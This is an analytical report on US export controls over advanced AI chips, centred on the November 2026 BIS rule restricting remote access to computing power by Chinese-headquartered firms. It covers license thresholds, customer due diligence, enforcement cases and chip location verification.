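The sponsors believed that BIS lacked clear authority to regulate remote access. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Lawler said that under existing laws and regulations, physical export controls did not apply to remote access. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, described the bill's aim: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

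The text of the 2018 act is a good argument that renting out computing power was not an export. It tells the president to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and it defines an item as a commodity, software or technology. It covers services only when Americans provide them for certain purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction or foreign military and intelligence services. If Congress had wanted to cover all computing services, it could have added them to that list. BIS's opinions supported this reading and had been public for years when Congress passed the act.

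Suddenly changing its interpretation would also have been risky for BIS in court. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. An interpretation that contradicted what BIS had told companies since 2009 would carry even less weight. The risk is limited, however, because the 2018 act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual kind of lawsuit against an agency. A company would probably have to argue that BIS had gone beyond its powers altogether, or raise the issue when BIS tried to punish it.

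Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat who supported the bill, was more careful than Lawler. He said the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access, which leaves room for BIS to restrict it indirectly. Even if renting out computing power is a service, BIS can still control the chip that provides it. The 2018 act directs the government to identify end uses that threaten national security and to restrict exports of controlled items for those uses. BIS can therefore require a license to ship a chip to Malaysia if the chip will be used to supply computing power to a company in Beijing.

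BIS had for years restricted remote access through conditions on hardware exports. The 2009 letter mentions License Exception APP, which let companies ship powerful computers to many countries without a license as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to them, "either physically or computationally". BIS decided not to apply this condition to cloud systems that spread work over many machines, because nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. That reason doesn't apply to INF Tech, which rented identifiable racks in a particular building. BIS took the same approach as the old exception in January 2026, when it attached conditions on remote users to H200 sales.

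In November 2026 BIS used this approach for its remote-access rule. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule materially narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP and a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), although his bill had not become law.

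Controlling the chip gives BIS a sound legal basis for restricting new shipments abroad, but a weaker one for regulating chips that are already there. BIS can regulate a change of use within a foreign country, because the 2018 act counts that as an in-country transfer. But a data center that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2025 has arguably made no such change. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements contestable.

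This approach also does not apply to chips inside the United States, because there is no export for which BIS could require a license. The table compares how the measures apply to a Chinese company that wants to train an ordinary commercial model on a large number of advanced chips.

| Measure | Renting from an American provider in Virginia | Renting from an independent company in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
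| Customer identification proposal, 2024 | The provider would identify the customer and might have to report the training | No effect |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | No effect | License needed before the chips reached Malaysia |
| Guidance of May 2025 | No license without knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use | No license without knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce could require a license | Commerce could require a license |
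| Control on the chip's end use | No effect | License needed to send chips for this use |

In June 2026 Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Cloud Security Act, another bill aimed at providers based in the United States. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. It would not require them to report anything or to turn away a Chinese customer.

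## Controlling remote access: the rule of November 2026

BIS published its remote-access rule on November 19, 2026, and put it into effect the same day. A seller now needs a license to supply chips to a data center abroad if it knows that the operator will rent a large amount of computing power to a company from China or another D:5 country. A few hundred of Nvidia's newer chips are enough to count as a large amount. The rule does not forbid renting out computing power.

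The text is 132 pages long and covers much more than rented computing power (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS also began requiring licenses for most shipments of advanced AI chips to five more countries, made it harder for foundries to accept work from unknown chip designers, and repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI", and a footnote cites an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The new term can mislead first-time readers, because "advanced SI semiconductors" are the advanced AI chips that BIS already controlled.

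### What triggers the license

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the new control in section 744.24 of the EAR. A seller needs a license when all of these conditions hold:

1. The goods are advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, or related software or technology.
2. The sale involves an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.
3. The seller knows that the goods will go into a data center that gives direct or indirect access to computing power "to or for" a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.
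4. That access adds up to more than 12,000,000 TPP.
5. The customer will use it for something other than a commercial recommender system, the software that chooses what a shopping site or social media app shows each user.

The new section depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data center can be in any foreign country. It applies to a data center in Osaka or Frankfurt if a Chinese company rents enough of the machines. Johnson describes the restriction as one on data centers in countries under an American arms embargo, but chips going there already needed a license.

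"Indirect" access presumably covers arrangements like Tencent's in Osaka, where an intermediary signed the contract. The words "to or for" seem to cover an operator that trains a model and gives it to a Chinese client. Without those words, a developer could avoid the rule by having an operator do the training.

The control also applies to American chips built into foreign products, such as a Japanese machine. Normally a foreign-made product with only a little American content is outside the EAR, but Morrison Foerster explains that sellers may not rely on that allowance here if they know of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

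The third condition depends on the seller's "knowledge" at the time of the sale. A distributor that sells 1,000 chips to a Japanese data center company and has no sign of a Chinese tenant needs no license under this section, even if a Chinese tenant later turns up. If that happens, the data center company becomes responsible.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H200, so its TPP is also about 15,800. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. Dividing the threshold by these scores gives the number of chips:

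12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

The table applies the same arithmetic to an older chip and to the slightly faster Blackwell chips that Nvidia sells in racks of 72.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | In complete machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 servers of eight chips |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 servers of eight chips |
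| B200 in ordinary servers | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers of eight chips |
| Blackwell in 72-chip racks | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks |

The threshold is equivalent to about 300 rack-mounted Blackwells, which would fill five racks and fit in a small room. They cost about $13.5 million at the $45,000 per chip that recent deals suggest, and they draw roughly half a megawatt. INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta come to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. The 36,000 chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia come to 1.44 billion TPP, or 120 times the threshold.

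A smaller customer could be above or below the limit, depending on the age of the chips it used. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives used about 300 servers there. The total was 11.98 million TPP, just under the limit, if each server held eight A100s, and about 38 million if each held eight H100s.

DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in about two months. Nvidia had slowed the H800's connections to other chips to satisfy the 2022 controls but left its TPP at the H100's level, so that cluster had about 32 million TPP. The same work would take about five months on 759 H100s, just below the new threshold. A developer willing to wait could therefore still train a good model of the 2024 generation on rented chips without anyone needing a license for the rental, but the newest models need far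 more computing power.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once, not how long it can use them. A company that rents 700 H100s for two years stays under the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a weekend does not.

BIS left some doubt about whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all D:5 customers combined. Its explanation refers in one place to access for "an entity" with a D:5 headquarters and in others to "companies". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s, or 1.58 million TPP, from the same data center. The operator can serve all ten freely if the threshold applies to each customer, but it is over the limit if their combined 15.8 million TPP counts. Morrison Foerster says companies should address the threshold and how BIS totals access in public comments, which are open until January 19, 2027. Until BIS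 answers, a cautious operator would add the ten together.

### Linked data centers

BIS also adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", because a limit on each building would be easy to avoid by using two. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites connected, digitally or otherwise, so that they pool resources, share work and keep copies of the same data, in effect operating as one.

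Suppose a Japanese operator rents H100s to Orchid Cloud, the Beijing company in the invented group, at two sites:

- Osaka: 500 × 15,800 = 7,900,000 TPP
- Tokyo: 400 × 15,800 = 6,320,000 TPP

Neither site exceeds 12 million. If the operator runs them as one system, the total is 14,220,000, and new chips for this service need a license. If the sites are separate, the operator can keep adding chips at each without a license until that site reaches the limit.

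Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve D:5 customers from those that serve everyone else. An operator could also cut the connection between Osaka and Tokyo and leave Orchid Cloud with 900 chips. The effect on Orchid Cloud would depend on how it uses the chips. Training one large model across two cities is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Running a finished model for customers is easy to split, since each request can go to either site. The aggregation test is thus much better suited to limiting training than to limiting use, although BIS says it is concerned about both.

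A customer might instead rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators and connect the machines itself. The definition is based on how the facilities are networked, so BIS could argue that the customer had linked them. But each operator would see only its own 700 chips, and the license requirement depends on what the seller or operator knows.

### Chips already abroad

BIS requires a license if a data center starts to provide computing power above the threshold to a D:5 company after the original export of the chips. The owner or the operator may have to apply, even if it took no part in the original purchase. A rule that applied only to new shipments would not cover much of the business, because chips last for years and data centers change tenants.

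An operator in Osaka that bought 2,000 H100s for Japanese banks in 2024 would therefore need a license to rent 1,000 of them to Orchid Cloud in 2027. Expanding an existing rental can also trigger the requirement. If Orchid Cloud already rents 600 H100s, its total is 9.5 million TPP, and another 200 would take it to 12.6 million.

The rule is harder to apply when a customer's owner changes. If a Chinese group buys a Singapore start-up that rents 1,000 H100s from a data center, the start-up now has a Chinese ultimate parent, and the data center is serving a D:5 company even though it has changed nothing itself. The wording about a data center that "starts providing" such access could cover this. If so, the operator has to keep checking who owns its customers for as long as the contracts run.

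Services that began before the rule get a grace period. An operator already providing computing power above the threshold to D:5 companies must obtain a license, not just apply for one, within 90 days of November 19 (by February 17, 2027) or "face future export restrictions". BIS's regulations allow it up to 90 days to decide an ordinary application or refer it to the president, so an operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer until the deadline. The comment period ends only four weeks before the deadline, so BIS is unlikely to adjust the threshold in time.

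The penalty is unusually indirect. BIS threatens to restrict the operator's future purchases but does not say that continuing the old service would be an illegal export, probably because an operator that keeps renting the same chips to the same customer has arguably made no new transfer. The threat may be enough to deter a company that needs each new generation of Nvidia's chips to stay in business, but an operator that plans to run its present chips until they wear out has less to lose.

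### Case-by-case review and recommender systems

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, a much more lenient standard than the presumption of denial for a Chinese company that buys chips through a foreign subsidiary. Orchid Singapore would face that presumption if it applied to buy a single H100, while BIS would consider on its merits a request from Orchid Cloud to rent 10,000 of them, or about 158 million TPP, from an independent company.

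One reasonable argument for the difference is that BIS can attach conditions to a rental and the operator can end it. BIS had already written such conditions into its January 2026 policy for selling H200s in China. But a developer that wants a trained model gets nearly the same benefit either way.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems removes a large amount of ordinary business from review. Without it, a data center might need a license to run product recommendations for shoppers in Jakarta. BIS exempted these systems because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba stand to benefit, because both run very large recommendation systems for customers outside China.

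The exemption for recommender systems is hard to enforce because they run on the same chips as other AI models. A tenant could run a recommender during the day and train a language model at night. Operators often can't see what their customers are running, as the company that wrote to BIS in 2008 pointed out. The technical difference between recommenders and language models is also shrinking. In 2025 the Chinese video app Kuaishou described OneRec, a recommender that generates its suggestions with the same kind of neural network as a language model. A shopping chatbot probably falls outside the exemption, even though it also recommends products.

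### Checking the customer

Data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters must now carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in a D:5 country or Macau.

This inquiry covers more customers than the license requirement does. Renting to a German company with a 10 percent Chinese shareholder needs no license, because neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent is in China, but the operator still has to find out about the shareholder and satisfy itself that nobody in China controls the company. The duty also applies to data center operators, which previously had little reason under the EAR to ask who owned their tenants.

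### The five added countries

BIS separately began requiring a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement has no TPP threshold and does not depend on who will use the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores the older requirements for the D:1 and D:4 countries, which the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced with a worldwide requirement. The firm says the rule allows 30 days, on certain conditions, for shipments already on their way.

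Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this license, but they must report regularly. Stan (2026) describes the reporting as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exclusion covers only the five-country requirement, so an American operator would still need a license under section 744.24 for chips that it knows it will rent to a Chinese company above the threshold. All the operators compared in the table are independent of China.

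| Operator and location | License to receive advanced AI chips | License if it will rent more than 12 million TPP to Orchid Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian or Japanese company in Johor, Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| American company in Johor | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| Japanese company in Osaka | No | Yes |
| American company in Virginia | No | No |

A Japanese cloud company in Johor must wait for a license, while an American competitor there files a report. This gives American cloud companies an advantage in some of the fastest-growing data center markets. BIS can defend the difference on the ground that it has far more power over an American parent than over a Japanese one.

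The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Operators that respond to the rule by moving from Johor to Manila could therefore become subject to it again if the Philippines is added. Commerce also intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It says the possible consequences include import restrictions, further chip licensing and a lower standing in the export control system. Import restrictions would hurt industries unrelated to chips, which gives governments a strong reason to cooperate.

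### Fewer options for foundries

A developer that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips could design its own and have a Taiwanese foundry make them. The foundry rule of January 2025 already required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, but it gave them several ways to overcome the presumption.

The November rule gives designers that BIS has not approved or authorized fewer ways to show that their chips are harmless. Which ways remain depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is. The tighter treatment applies to designers in places where AI chips now need a license, including Singapore and Malaysia. A company like Sophgo that set up a design subsidiary in Singapore would therefore face more scrutiny than before November, but the same limits also burden genuine Singaporean designers.

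### A BIS rule that BIS did not write

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written the text and directed the work. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York research institute, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The announcement came during a public quarrel over Megaspeed, in which the Treasury Secretary had accused Commerce of ignoring reports about the company. A few days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that the rule could help Commerce push back against its critics. Crediting the text to other departments did little to help Commerce do that.

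The rule is binding regardless of who drafted it, because BIS issued it under its own powers in the 2018 act. The practical concern is interpretation. BIS has to explain the threshold, decide applications and punish violations, but its officials did not draft the language that operators are asking about. Treasury's part may also explain why the rule includes import restrictions and threats against whole countries, which are more familiar from trade and sanctions policy than from chip licensing.

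### Malaysia and the other governments

Malaysia has the most at stake of the five countries. Data centers and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (about $31 billion) of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the total, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Investors reacted to the rule within a day, and shares in MN Holdings, an engineering contractor, fell by as much as 19 percent on November 17, according to figures from The Edge Malaysia cited in EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

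A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects with mostly Chinese customers could have trouble raising money. An anonymous source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the future capacity operators had signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. The same source said operators had reserved electricity well ahead of demand to lock in the price, so some of that capacity was speculative before the rule. Others in the industry expected data centers with broader businesses, such as hosting social media and online shops, to suffer less.

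Malaysia's first response was cooperative. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on November 18 that operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of data center services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The ministry planned to contact the operators of 117 approved projects once the US had officially told it what was required (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

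By December 1 Johari was less accommodating. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he told parliament Malaysia could not enforce the controls "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and had asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers. The complaint is only partly convincing, since Bloomberg had traced billions of dollars of Megaspeed's imports through Malaysian trade records, though those records evidently do not cover every customer.

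The new rule will give the United States a much better list of chip buyers in Malaysia, because most buyers there now need a license and sellers must report shipments to the American buyers. The 2018 act keeps this information confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. If Washington wants Malaysian customs officers to look for the chips, it could easily make the case for giving Malaysia the names.

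Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not on Chinese or other foreign ones. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he described the condition as a requirement that American companies send chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The remote-access rule contains no such requirement, and its strictest provisions apply to non-American buyers, nearly the reverse of the division he offered to accept. He may have been describing a demand from the wider trade negotiations. He also rejected any ban on Chinese companies investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, but the rule does not impose one.

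Beijing had already criticized the May 2026 guidance, which only restated an existing requirement for Chinese subsidiaries. The November rule puts much more Chinese computing power at risk, and it took effect during the trade truce. American officials can argue that the truce suspended a rule about ownership and did not cover AI chips.

### Too weak or too broad

The case for tighter controls is better known, because ByteDance's and Tencent's arrangements were public. John Moolenaar, the House committee chair, welcomed the rule for closing the loophole that such deals used. The rule goes a long way toward closing it, since any rental on their scale now needs a license, wherever the foreign data center is, and most of the operators in Southeast Asia need one just to receive chips.

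The rule's main weakness is that it still depends heavily on officials' discretion and operators' honesty. Case-by-case review lets a future administration approve large rentals without changing the rule. A Chinese company can stay under 12 million TPP at each of several operators, pass off other work as exempt recommender work, or rent in Virginia. A lower threshold would make splitting harder, but it would also cover more small customers whose projects matter little to national security.

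The rule already produces some odd cases at the present level. Volvo Cars, for example, counts as having a Chinese ultimate parent. If it rented 350 B200s from a German cloud company to develop driver-assistance software, it would have 12.6 million TPP, and the cloud company would need an American license. BIS could well approve the application, but the delay might be reason enough for Volvo to choose a cloud company with data centers in the United States, where the rule does not apply.

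The rule is broad partly because BIS cannot tell from outside what a cluster of chips is doing. A limit on hardware is easier to check than a limit on the kind of model, and driver-assistance software can have military uses. These reasons justify having a threshold but do little to justify this one. Chips improve quickly, and reaching 12 million TPP already takes less than half as many B200s as H100s. If the threshold stays fixed, it will cover ever smaller groups of machines.

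### The argument over earlier deployments

Operators that rented to Chinese companies before November have a separate concern because, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those arrangements.

The operators have a strong defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published its view that supplying computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, concludes that American controls did not previously bar data centers from providing remote access in places where the hardware would have needed a license. In May 2026, BIS (2026) also told "bona fide" data center operators that they could keep using the chips they had. As Holland & Knight pointed out, BIS did not define "bona fide", so operators could not be sure that the assurance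 covered them.

The government could reply by citing the wording of the older headquarters test, which since 2023 has required sellers to get a license for chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Indosat bought its racks only after the seller had found INF Tech to use them, so an official could argue that the chips were for INF Tech all along, even though Indosat owned them. The argument would be much weaker for a data center that bought its chips first and looked for tenants afterward.

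Even in the Indosat case, the government would have trouble explaining why it needed a new rule if the old one already covered tenants. BIS calls the controls new and describes them as an extension, which suggests that the earlier requirement did not cover remote customers. A court would also have to ask whether a company could have known in 2024 that "for" included renting, when BIS's published opinions suggested that it did not.

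This dispute makes the February deadline harder for operators. To keep a large Chinese customer, an operator has to apply for a license and describe a service that may have been running for years. If BIS considers the original shipment unlawful, the operator will have supplied much of the evidence in its application. An operator that ends the contract does not have to apply but loses the customer, and one that continues without a license risks being cut off from new chips.

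## Finding out who is behind a customer

A data center operator has to work out which of its customers have a Chinese parent before it can decide whether it needs a license by February. A chip seller has the same problem with its buyers, and under strict liability it can break the law without noticing. Both rely mostly on documents that the customer supplies or someone else has compiled. A customer that wants to hide its parent can often ensure that these documents are all accurate but of no use in identifying the parent.

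### Company registers

The cheapest check is the company register in the country where the customer is incorporated. In Singapore, anyone can buy a company's profile for a few dollars and see its directors and shareholders. A seller who looked up Megaspeed in 2024 would have found one shareholder, Swiftdata. The seller could then have bought Swiftdata's profile, and that of each owner above it, until they reached either a person or a company registered somewhere like the British Virgin Islands, where the register does not show shareholders to the public.

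A shareholder may also be a nominee, who holds the shares for somebody else. Since June 2025, Singapore company profiles have shown whether a shareholder is a nominee, but only public agencies can see who the real owner is.

Many governments now collect the names of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. These records are mainly for the police and tax authorities, so they are of little use to a chip distributor.

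| Place | Beneficial ownership records | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Companies file them with the registrar | Public agencies |
| Malaysia | Companies file them with the registrar | Authorities and the company itself |
| Hong Kong | Each company keeps its own | Law enforcement |
| United Arab Emirates | Companies file them with their licensing authority | Authorities |

Even officials with access to these records depend on what the companies declared. There are few comparable figures on the records' accuracy, which is hard to measure because a false filing looks much like a true one. BIS acknowledged the general problem in the Federal Register when it introduced the Affiliates Rule, citing "limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions".

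Mainland China publishes the shareholders of ordinary companies, which makes it more open in this respect than some offshore centers. But the Chinese databases that make those records easy to search have cut off many users abroad in recent years. A seller outside China may therefore have to buy the same information from a Western vendor.

Registers are even less reliable for finding where a company has its headquarters, which matters most for AI chips. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, and firms that handle corporate paperwork will supply one. A company run from Shanghai can therefore have a local director and address in Singapore.

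### Names, contracts and payments

Most sellers also run the customer's name through screening software, which compares it with government lists and with a vendor's ownership data. This works well for established companies but poorly for new ones. It can also miss a listed buyer that uses another name. Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, agreed to plead guilty in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university that BIS had put on the Entity List a decade earlier. The university had ordered under the name of a "CAD center", and some of Cadence's employees in China knew who the customer was.

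A customer's name can be a warning sign. In the Florida case over 400 A100 chips, prosecutors say the accused bought the chips through a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which had never done real estate business. No list would have flagged that name, but a salesperson might have asked why a real estate company wanted data center processors.

A seller can ask the customer to sign a statement naming the end user and promising not to resell. The statement can later serve as evidence of the seller's good faith or as grounds for ending the contract, but a smuggler will sign it too. It is more useful if it gives the seller the right to visit the site and count the machines.

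The source of a payment is harder to disguise. In August 2025 federal prosecutors in California charged two people who ran a small company, ALX Solutions, with sending Nvidia's H100s and other chips to China. The company's paperwork named recipients in Singapore and Malaysia, but prosecutors say the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. A bank or supplier that compared the payer with the recipient could have seen the mismatch. That comparison would not have caught a buyer that paid from its own bank account in Singapore.

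### Who uses a rented chip

A data center operator knows more about its customer than a seller does, because it keeps dealing with the customer after the sale. It knows who opened the account, who pays, which internet addresses the customer connects from, and how heavily the chips are used. Most of this information is much less useful if the customer resells the computing power.

Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 800 H100s to a Singapore cloud company with no Chinese owners, and the cloud company rents 760 of them to Orchid Cloud in Beijing:

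760 × 15,800 = 12,008,000 TPP

Orchid Cloud is now just over the threshold in the remote-access rule, which covers indirect access. But the operator's customer is a Singapore cloud company that passes every check, and only that company knows about Orchid Cloud. The operator can require it by contract to disclose its own customers, but then has to rely on its answer. If there is a second reseller in the chain, even the first may not know who the end user is. Tencent and Shenzhen University both rented through intermediaries.

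Usage patterns help a little. Training a large model typically keeps hundreds of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data, while demand from shoppers or chatbot users rises and falls with the time of day. An operator can therefore question a tenant that claims to run product recommendations but whose usage looks like training. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers keep records of their customers and use such billing and technical data to verify what large customers are doing. But an operator cannot tell from these data whose model is being trained. Internet addresses do not reliably identify the customer either, because engineers in Beijing can connect through a rented server in Singapore.

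Customer identification can show that a real company opened an account, who signed for it and who paid, but not whom that company is working for or who will have a copy of the model when the rental ends.

Customers are easiest to identify when they have no reason to hide. Until November 2026, most Chinese renters had none, because renting was legal. ByteDance and Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, dealt with their suppliers openly enough for reporters to find the contracts. Large rentals now need a license, so these companies have more reason to use an intermediary, and operators can expect the records to get worse.

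The conditions for selling H200s in China give this job to an even less suitable party, the recipient, which must apply "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" (Federal Register, 2026). The recipient is usually a Chinese company screening other Chinese companies on behalf of a foreign government, and it gains nothing by finding a problem.

### What Nvidia now asks of cloud companies

Nvidia has more leverage over data centers than any registrar does, because they need its next generation of chips, and in November 2026 it began to use that leverage. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company now wants neoclouds, young companies that specialize in renting out AI processors, to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates chips to them. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing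 strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China.

Nvidia's revenue test limits the share of a provider's revenue that comes from China, not the amount of computing power it supplies there. A provider with $1 billion in annual revenue could pass with $490 million from Chinese customers. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, that would pay for about 28,000 chips running all year. The license requirement begins at 760 H100s, so a provider could pass Nvidia's test and still need a license for most of its Chinese business.

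The customer lists are likely to be more useful. Nvidia can compare them across providers and could notice a company that splits its rental among several operators to stay under the threshold. But the lists include only direct customers, so they also miss companies that rent through resellers.

Extra checks also burden honest buyers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, who supports new safeguards but says they risk "vilifying an entire region". He said customers there that had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance.

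### What BIS can check for itself

Unlike a private company, BIS can demand records under threat of penalty and send officers to check in person, but it has few people to do this. It has fewer than 600 employees for all of its work, including licensing and rule-writing. In 2025 it had 11 export control officers stationed abroad, and only one covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up 23 percent from $191 million the year before.

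An end-use check is a visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be. In fiscal year 2023, BIS carried out about 1,500 checks, a record at the time, in some 60 countries. That is about 136 for each officer abroad, although agents from the United States and embassy staff do some of them. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to machine tools. In China, officers need the commerce ministry's cooperation to make a visit.

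Megaspeed and its affiliates alone imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware in under three years, nearly 20 times BIS's annual budget. The new rules add to the agency's work by requiring it to review applications for most shipments to five more countries and for large rentals everywhere abroad. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for choosing those five, and asks whether better enforcement of the old controls would have done as much.

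The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can extend its reach by threatening foreign companies. Its November rule named Entity List designations and temporary export bans as possible responses to foreign persons who help with evasion. BIS could also pay for information. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026, and the bill went to the House. It would reward and protect whistleblowers who report export violations to BIS, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Employees who see shipments leave can report facts that ownership databases don't contain. Tips also have a good precedent, since Singapore's $390 million server fraud case began with an anonymous one.

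### Prosecutions and penalties

A person who willfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher. The table lists the main AI chip cases of 2025 and 2026, along with two large settlements over the tools used to design and make chips.

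| Case | Amount | Step taken |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence, design tools for a listed university | More than $140 million in penalties | Agreed to plead guilty, July 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s, with more shipments stopped | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Houston businessman | At least $160 million in H100s and H200s | Guilty plea, made public December 2025 |
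| Applied Materials, equipment for SMIC | $252 million penalty | Civil settlement, February 2026 |
| Super Micro co-founder and others | $2.5 billion in servers | Charged March 2026; co-founder pleaded not guilty |

Both corporate penalties in the table concern companies whose staff knew who the customer was. Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, shipped machines to SMIC through its plant in South Korea after BIS listed SMIC, and its penalty was twice the value of the sales. The AI chip cases are mostly against individuals and small trading firms. Prosecutors can reasonably start there, but these cases put little pressure on large sellers to ask better questions about their customers.

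The cases also show how smugglers defeat inspections. In the Houston investigation, prosecutors say workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the group filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers so that auditors would find the expected number of machines while the real ones were in China. Because such methods can fool inspectors, many in Congress want chips to report their own location.

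### Measuring where a chip is

Satellite positioning works badly inside a data center and is easy to fake, so most proposals rely on timing. A trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

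maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 600 kilometers away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. Real signals travel through optical fiber at about two-thirds of the speed of light and take indirect routes, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit.

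The measurement can show that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. A chip can delay its reply and seem farther away than it is, but it cannot seem closer, because it cannot reply before the request arrives. A slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling because network congestion can also cause it, and a chip that is switched off does not reply at all. The method is also less useful close to China. Fuzhou is about 250 kilometers from Taipei, so a reply to a Taipei landmark in 2 milliseconds, which allows for a distance of up to 300 kilometers, does not rule out a chip on the mainland.

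The check fails if smugglers can extract the secret key, because they could then leave a small computer near the landmark to reply in place of a chip that had gone to Shenzhen. The random number prevents them from reusing old replies.

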